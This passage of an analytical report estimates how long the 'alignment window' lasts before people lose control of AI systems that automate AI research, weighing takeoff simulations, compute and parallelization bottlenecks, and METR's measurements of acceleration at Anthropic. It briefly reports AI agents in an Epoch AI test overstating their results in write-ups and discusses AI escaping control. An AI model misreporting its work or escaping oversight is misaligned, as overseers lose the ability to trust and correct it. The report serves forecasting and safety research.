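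People probably couldn't closely supervise a million such researchers, which is the main reason to put the end of the window around here. But they could lose control earlier or later, because ability at AI research is not the same as ability to escape control. The simulation uses one number for everything an AI can do, so it doesn't model the two abilities separately.

Moving the end point gives these windows, with all the inputs at their medians:

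| Years of progress before people lose control | Derived window (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 26 |

Better control would therefore make the window much longer in the median case. Keeping control for six years of progress instead of three would add about 19 months, because software would be improving ever more slowly by then. If r were 2.4, most of this extra time would disappear.

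Davidson and Houlden estimate that six years of progress would produce what AI 2027 calls a superintelligent AI researcher. Such an AI is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. They estimate that this would take 26 months from when AI matches the best human programmers, while AI 2027 forecast eight months. Their simulations give about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's.

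The end point also depends on how much progress counts as a year's worth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models did. Three years of progress at the older pace would take 12 to 18 months at the newer one, even before full automation. People who judge by recent experience may therefore imagine a more distant end point than the simulation uses.

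The simulation's starting pace may also be too slow. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Davidson and Houlden's assumption amounts to a factor of 4. If training efficiency was already doubling every two to three months, and full automation still made the doubling eight times as fast, 24 doublings would take two and a half to four months. But the paper measures progress in catching up with abilities that other models already had, which may be easier than creating new ones, so its figure isn't a direct estimate of progress at the frontier.

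### Time to retrain

With training runs of three months, the shortest windows in the sensitivity table are hard to believe, because a company couldn't finish even one run in two months.

Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In this variant, the chance of three years of progress in one year was 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19%. In matching simulations without retraining, the chances were 56% and 17%.

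Retraining would make ten years of progress slightly more likely because training runs can become longer again when progress slows, and the extra training time yields more capable AI. With the median inputs, the variant adds only a day or two to the seven-month window.

An earlier research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found a much bigger delay in some cases. Its spreadsheet model starts when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today and the latest training run took 100 days. Computing power is then split evenly between research and continuous retraining. In one case, retraining increases the time until software becomes infinitely good (which the simple equation allows) from 5 months to 16. If the initial training run took only 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time.

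The results differ because the spreadsheet assumes that companies haven't shortened their training runs in advance, which is more likely if full automation comes suddenly. Doubling or tripling the seven months gives a window of 15 to 22 months. This estimate is rough because the spreadsheet's delays apply to the whole explosion, not just its first three years.

### What would make the window longer or shorter

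The simulation includes no pauses for people to understand new systems, make them safe or check the legal risks. Any such pause would make the window longer than the derived seven months. The simulation also has all the AI researchers working to make AI more capable, so moving some to alignment would slow progress too.

The derived window is too long because it leaves out growth in chips, and how much too long depends on how fast software improves. In the median case, if chips kept contributing at their recent rate, they would add about 0.3 years of progress in seven months. That alone would shorten the window by about three weeks. More chips would also let the company run more AI researchers and experiments, which would shorten it further.

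Chips matter much more when software improves slowly. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the effect of full automation when r is below 1 and computing power keeps growing. The number of AI researchers then grows with the number of chips, faster than human research teams have grown. Each software improvement also leads to further, smaller improvements, so the calculator multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − r), which is 2.5 when r is 0.6.

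With Davidson's best-guess inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast, so three years of progress would take about 17 months. This derived figure is a far better guide to a world without a software intelligence explosion than the 12 years in the sensitivity table. A low r might therefore make the median window twice as long or slightly longer, but the window would probably not last a decade.

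Data could slow progress in either case. The simulation assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. In a later article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that this assumption may have made its earlier forecasts too aggressive. Some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which companies obtained by filtering the internet and paying human experts. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to produce better data itself.

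Forethought adds that AI learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and examples. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and AI still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something well. AI could create these examples itself, but that takes time and computing power.

Forethought expects these problems to slow the early part of an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. It suggests, as an illustration, that every step might take 50% longer, which would extend the derived window in the median case from seven months to 11. A delay at this stage would be especially useful for alignment because AI could already do research but would not yet have reached the end point.

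*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a newer model, gives a similarly wide range. It includes growth in computing power and focuses on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. With the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, it gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that this takes less than three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. The period modeled starts before full automation of AI research and ends well after three years of progress, so it should be longer than the derived window. These estimates are compatible with a window of several months, but they also leave a substantial chance that AI would take years to become superintelligent.

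## Would shortages of computing power for experiments lengthen the window?

A shortage of computing power would probably lengthen the alignment window, but the evidence is compatible with anything from no effect to a few extra years. The seven-month estimate derived from Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that extra thinking always speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. If AI research depends on computing power as heavily as manufacturing depends on equipment, three years' worth of progress would take roughly a year or more after full automation, however many AI researchers a company ran.

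### The argument for a longer window

The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers improve AI software mainly by running experiments, because theory rarely predicts which ideas will work.
2. Experiments need chips.
3. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, but no more chips.
4. Extra thinking can only partly make up for missing experiments. AI researchers could choose and design experiments better than people do, but at some point they would be getting nearly everything they could out of each one.

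If all four are true, the number of chips eventually sets the pace of progress. The pace would then fall, because each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit 11 times and data five times. Some researchers thought companies could solve the problem by adding chips, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have much more trouble telling good ones from bad ones. If so, a large number of AI-written proposals might increase the demand for experiments.

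The dispute is mostly about the last two premises. A company with a fixed stock of chips can still run more experiments if each one needs less computation, and nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace experiments.

### How easily thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more computing power per worker. A high σ means that one input easily replaces the other. The standard formula for combining them is:

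research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is thinking. Both start at 1, and the formula gives them equal weight. When σ is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. When σ is below 1, growth in L alone can't raise research input above a fixed limit.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, full automation multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. The table shows what that achieves with a fixed stock of chips:

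| σ | Research input with 900 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking | Shortest time for three years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 years |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 13 months |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 2 months |
| 0.91 | 17 | about 1,000 | 2 days |
| 1 | 30 | none | no minimum |

The limits follow Tom Davidson's calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which treats research input as the speed of software progress relative to today. The other figures come from the same formula. The last column assumes software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress at the old pace. If chips kept contributing at their recent rate, the three years in the top row would fall to two, and the 13 months to 11.

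Weighting the two inputs equally may give thinking too much weight. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on OpenAI's spending. With that weight, 900 times the thinking raises research input only about tenfold even if σ is 1, and the limit at a σ of 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

A shortage of experiments can also stop progress from accelerating long before research input reaches its limit. At a σ of 0.83, full automation still makes research input ten times as large. But doubling the amount of thinking again adds only 14%, compared with 41% when σ is 1. With Forethought's other median assumptions, r (the returns to research effort) would then be about 0.5 at full automation instead of 1.2. For r to start above 1, σ would have to be at least about 0.95. (Both figures are derived by replacing the fixed weight on thinking in Forethought's formula for r with the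 weight that each σ implies after a 900-fold rise.)

So a σ only slightly below 1 could turn a software intelligence explosion into a large but temporary speed-up. The window would then be closer to 17 months than to seven, with 17 months being the figure derived earlier for a low r and a growing supply of chips.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

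The method uses the fact that computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If thinking and computing power are good substitutes, companies should have bought so much more computing power that it took up a growing share of their research spending. If they are poor substitutes, that share should have fallen.

The share grew, and Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, with equal weights, 900 times as much thinking would raise research input about 300-fold, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter. Forethought's exponents would then give an r of 2.4, which would shorten the derived window to about three months.

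But Whitfill and Wu also tried counting experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation costs less. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if thinking were a poor replacement for them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

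The two estimates have opposite implications for an explosion. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. That makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on this number could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

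The baseline estimate uses better data, but allowing for the size of training runs changes the answer completely, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right thing to measure. The baseline is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and, by the calculation above, low enough to stop software progress from accelerating after full automation.

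The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Suppose a company has as much computing power for research as for training its largest model. It can run one full-sized experiment, or 1,000 experiments a thousandth of the size. If the small ones are just as informative, the company gets 1,000 times as many useful experiments, but it gets this gain only once. To overcome the shortage, AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments as the largest models grew. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but say more data are needed to settle how far such extrapolation could go.

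### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against a software intelligence explosion in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think researchers also need the data that experiments produce. Of the areas of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. They doubt this is a coincidence, although they can't tell from it how well thinking could replace experiments.

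For that, they use one study of American manufacturing, which estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7. They argue that with a value this low, an explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science. They admit that all this evidence is weak and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research, but they consider an explosion unlikely by default.

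Most of Davidson's replies in the Forethought note are reasons to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, whereas full automation would change it by a factor of hundreds. These studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. That would be impossible with a σ of 0.71, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 5.7 even with unlimited thinking.

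He also points out that estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise production around their most plentiful input. Factories may need years or decades for this, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This fits with his highest-ranked reply, that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work without large experiments. For example, AI researchers might extrapolate from small experiments or build better tools around existing models.

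Davidson also argues that if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion, removing the fixed limit. This doesn't help if only frontier-sized experiments are informative, because companies would use the efficiency gains to make their frontier models better. But Davidson notes that training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet software progress did not slow down.

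That is good evidence that frontier-sized experiments weren't the main limit in the past, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. A company with a few thousand human researchers may be short of people to design and interpret experiments. If it had 900 times as much thinking available but could run only the same number of experiments, that number could become the main constraint.

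Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. He gives a tentative 10–40% chance that, without extra hardware, effective compute for training grows by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year. Five orders of magnitude is about five years of progress by Davidson and Houlden's measure, so a smaller explosion could still bring three years of progress in a few months.

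He seems too confident about the early stages. He argues that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. But after a 900-fold rise in thinking, research input is three times as large at a σ of 1 as at 0.83, and further thinking adds much less at the lower value. The seven-month estimate holds near the top of his range, but near the bottom, software progress would slow down from the day of full automation. His conclusion holds at the lower end only if experiments come to need less computing power.

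Even a severe shortage might only postpone an explosion, because AI would also help to design and produce chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research in several parts of the economy at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. A delay of a few years would still allow much more time for alignment work than seven months.

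### Chips also have to run the AI researchers

AIs that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the computing power needed for thinking and deliberately leaves out what experiments need.

In the model, AI has to improve in two ways for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. It has to take over more research tasks, and it has to do each task with less computation. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a company has to spread the same chips over more work. If it becomes more efficient without taking over more tasks, research waits for people to do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.61. (This measures how easily one research task can replace another, so it isn't an estimate of σ for thinking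 and experiments.)

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. Including a shortage of computing power for experiments would presumably lower the 49% figure, since it adds another way for the feedback loop to fail.

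The biggest unknown is how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the model's other inputs.

### How many researchers can work at once

As Ho and Whitfill noted, the usual equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any moment. The usual penalty for duplicated work doesn't capture this limit, because even with that penalty, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

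Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, says that better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the limit. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use many AI agents.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers, but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
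- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Experiments are one reason for the limit, because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose each round of research takes a week of thinking and then a week of computation that nobody can split up. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast would finish a round in a little over seven days instead of 14. Progress would be about twice as fast, and a million more researchers working on the same line of research wouldn't shorten the week of computation. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

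The other reason is coordination. Copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision settled on a few similar approaches unless people gave them different starting points. On the other hand, AI researchers can share code and results instantly and don't need years of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

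Nobody has measured the limit, so its effect on the window is guesswork. Davidson and Houlden already assume heavy duplication, with 30 times as many researchers making progress only 2.8 times as fast. If the limit also cut the initial speed-up from 8 to 4, the derived window would roughly double, from seven months to about 15. If the limit only started to matter later, it would lengthen the window less. By the earlier estimate, three years of progress would give a company about 30 times as many AI researchers, and much of the remaining gain would come from those researchers being faster and more capable. Trammell lists greater intelligence among the ways AI could speed up research without more parallel workers.

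Trammell suggests an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### The time between rounds of improvement

An explosion also depends on how long it takes to turn one improvement into a better AI that can work on the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time. Most models leave it out because their equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, and researchers have to finish one step before they can use its result in the next.

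Ord proves that AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If that time is fixed, even large improvements can't make ability infinite, because only a finite number of finite steps fit into any finite period.

An old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI designs computers, and each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and after four years the model gives infinitely fast computers. Now suppose, as an illustrative addition to Solomonoff's example, that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take just under four years, and then speed doubles every month. Speed stays finite, but computers become about 4,000 times as fast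 in the following year.

Ord finds it very unlikely that AI companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving how a model is trained takes months, and replacing the current technology for making chips could take decades. So Ord expects progress to accelerate for a while, settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and eventually level off.

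A minimum generation time therefore limits the pace of progress without delaying the start of the acceleration. How much it lengthens the window depends on how fast progress is at that limit. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if self-improvement only made it ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Three years of progress would then take less than four months, which is shorter than the derived median window.

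Training runs are the most obvious long step in AI development. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, retraining stretches a moderate intelligence explosion from eight months to 27, and a very fast one from 1.3 months to 4.6. The absolute delay is smallest in the fastest explosions, when people would most need the extra time.

A long generation time also has a drawback for alignment. A company could finish only two three-month training runs in seven months. If it still made three years' worth of progress in that time, and released that progress only through newly trained models, each model would be about a year and a half of progress ahead of the last. Ord points out that bigger jumps between models leave society less chance to learn from AI of intermediate ability. Those systems were Davidson's original reason for wanting a slow takeoff.

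### Would alignment research slow down as much?

A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow alignment research less than capabilities research if alignment researchers can rely on tests that need little of it. So far they often can, as when Wen and colleagues mostly used small models and Chen and colleagues needed only short training runs. Conceptual research needs hardly any experiments, although AIs doing this research would still need chips to run on.

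A shortage might also mean that moving AI researchers to alignment slows capabilities research less. If experiments are the main constraint on capabilities research, much of the available thinking adds little to it. Suppose a company with 900 times its original amount of thinking moves half of its AI researchers to alignment. The research input for capabilities falls by 29% if σ is 1, by 14% if σ is 0.83, and by 5% if σ is 0.71. These figures come from the formula above and assume that the company can't use the AI researchers' chips for anything else. If it can, it would prefer to run fewer AI researchers and more experiments, and alignment work would have to compete with those experiments for chips.

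However, a shortage adds the most time if only experiments on very large models are informative, and in that case small alignment experiments may not be informative either. The weak-supervision result, for instance, didn't clearly carry over to a full-scale model. If alignment researchers also needed large experiments, they would compete with everyone else for scarce chips, and commercial pressure would favour using the chips for capabilities research.

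The other two things that slow AI progress don't clearly favour alignment. Conceptual work may be especially hard to divide among thousands of AI researchers, since each argument depends on earlier ones. Long training runs also delay some alignment work, because researchers can't study a new model until training has produced something to study.

Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up capabilities relative to safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up safety research as well, but note that many protective measures depend on slower work in the physical world. People also need time to read results, argue about them and decide whether to trust the next system. Any slowdown that adds months to the window gives them more of that time, even if it slows AI-led alignment research as much as everything else.

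## How much does AI speed up AI research before full automation?

By autumn 2026, AI had probably sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its rate a year or two earlier. This figure follows from METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Some of the speed-up that takeoff models expect at full automation of AI research has therefore already happened.

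An early speed-up shortens the part of the alignment window before full automation. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would take four years to go from today's level to doing all AI research at the pace of progress of the early 2020s. If the pace instead rose steadily from two to four times that, it would take 16 months. Anyone who assumed the early-2020s pace would expect far more time with useful, controllable AI than they would get.

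But the more AI speeds up research before full automation, the smaller the jump when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of 8 compares software progress after full automation with its pace in 2020–2024. If AI had already made software progress four times as fast, full automation would only double the pace. The seven months derived for the period after full automation would stay about the same, because the simulation starts at eight times the 2020–2024 pace either way. But people would already have had some practice at keeping up with AI-driven research.

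### What makes the acceleration gradual or sudden

If AI took over another 20% of all research tasks each year, research output in Davidson's 2023 model would be at least 1.25 times as high after one year, 1.7 times after two, 2.5 times after three and 5 times after four. So most of the speed-up comes late, even when automation is steady. If most tasks are about equally hard for AI, it could take them over at almost the same time, and the speed-up would be more abrupt.

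*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes AI's contribution as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each category of research work. Weak AI can help with the early categories, while the later ones need more intelligence. Progress looks smooth if the curves rise one after another, and jumps if several are steep at once. The article suggests watching for work that current models can do but the previous generation couldn't, because the current models are helping to build the next ones.

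If AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, there is also less progress left to make afterwards. Forethought points out that if AI that does all the research can make software progress 30 times as fast, slightly weaker AI may already have made it 10 times as fast and used up many of the easy improvements. A simulation that starts at full automation and ignores this will overestimate the intelligence explosion.

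### A simulation with a five-year run-up

Davidson and Houlden tested this with a variant of their simulation that starts before full automation. At first, AI speeds up software progress by 10%. The speedup then grows linearly over five years, to a final value between 2 and 32 times the speed without AI. They chose five years because they expect computing power for AI could keep growing rapidly for about that long, doubling 12 times.

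They also changed two inputs, since software is less advanced at the earlier starting point. The median r rises from 1.2 to 1.7, because they no longer subtract the progress researchers will make before full automation. The median distance to effective limits rises from 11 to 14 years of progress.

| Amount of progress | Period | Gradual run-up | Start at full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
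| At least 3 years | One year | 59% | 56% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 48% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 32% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 24% | 12% |

It seems odd that a gradual run-up would nearly double the chance of ten years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because r is higher and the limits are more distant.

Another possible reason is that, in the equations, each doubling of software speeds up the next one by as much as it would if AI were already doing all the research, even on the first day of the run-up. With the median inputs, three years of overall progress are over in less than a year and a half, before a third of the run-up has passed (derived from the published equations). In reality, better software adds much less to the research effort while people still do most of the work. So the 32% is probably too high,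 and it isn't good evidence that a gradual start leads to a bigger explosion.

### What Anthropic has measured

The most direct measure of automation is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

Five months of data from one company can't support a forecast of when AI will do most of the work. For every hour of work that AI did in this way, people were more closely involved in 99 hours in March and about three in August. If that ratio kept halving every month, AI would do 90% of the work in this way by early 2027. But the remaining work probably includes the hardest tasks, and Anthropic reports that its models are still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

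The share also doesn't show how much AI speeds up research, because some of the work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic didn't save four years of research time.

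Other figures from Anthropic have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

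Staff surveys are weak evidence anyway. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, for its small sample, its broad questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR noted that earlier research had found people's answers to such surveys poorly calibrated. It also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

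Some of Anthropic's tests have a clearer measure of success. In one, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is real AI research work, but the model doesn't have to choose the goal or the measure of success.

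### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers four times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because they still have to wait for experiments and part of the progress comes from extra chips. Estimates of the resulting speedup vary widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

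Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that overall progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying that they would need to work about eight times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a similar answer. If chips supply half of progress and don't speed up, software progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall pace. In their model, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of thinking speed, so researchers would have to think nine times as fast. A fourfold gain would make software progress twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. (These conversions are derived, and they treat the productivity gain as if everyone simply thought faster.)

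Anthropic's figure of 40 therefore looks too high. It would be right only if thinking mattered much less to AI research than it does in these models. If the staff's estimate of four was roughly correct, AI was already noticeably speeding up progress in March.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR avoided the conversion by looking at how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

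The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years of its earlier progress in one year.

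The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

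Estimating how much of this is due to AI takes more guesswork. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives the figure of 1.7 times. If all of AI's effect came through software, which supplies half of progress, software progress would be about 2.4 times as fast. By Davidson and Houlden's equation, researchers could achieve the same speedup by thinking roughly six times as fast as before.

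Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so the same acceleration may not apply to conceptual alignment research or to the general abilities an AI would need to take power.

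Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more uncertain private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

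The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Can AI invent new training methods?

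So far, AI seems to have sped up research mainly through engineering and well-defined experiments. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could also supply the ideas. The AI had to invent a machine-learning technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent human paper it had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

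The AI agents could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for research that nobody can check with a simple score. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

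The test covers only one technique, and it sets a high standard because Epoch AI compared the agents with a published success, while human researchers try many ideas that fail. An AI company could also run thousands of attempts and keep the best. Even so, a gain of 15% is far from what full automation requires.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. It argues that most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and that much of AI research isn't like that.

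These results are compatible with METR's. If AI does the engineering and people supply the ideas, research can go about twice as fast while AI is still poor at inventing new methods. Anthropic argues that inventing new methods may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is probably true of a moderate speed-up, but as AI does more of the routine work, the pace depends more on how quickly people can choose what to work on.

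### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A twofold speed-up doesn't mean that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to make progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- the long-run return to research effort
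- how much a gain in AI ability adds to research effort
- how much AI ability a gain in software efficiency brings

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index raises research productivity by 9%, while a product of 1 would require 15%. These estimates imply a product of about 0.6 (calculated for this report).

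At 0.6, the feedback loop still amplifies growth from other sources. If the number of researchers and chips grows steadily, that growth improves the software, which improves the AI, which adds to the research effort, and so on in shrinking steps. Progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the pace that the outside inputs alone would produce. At 0.8, it would settle at five times that pace. (These multipliers are also derived from the test and assume that the loop's strength stays fixed.) So METR could be right that progress has doubled while Cunningham and colleagues are also right that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining.

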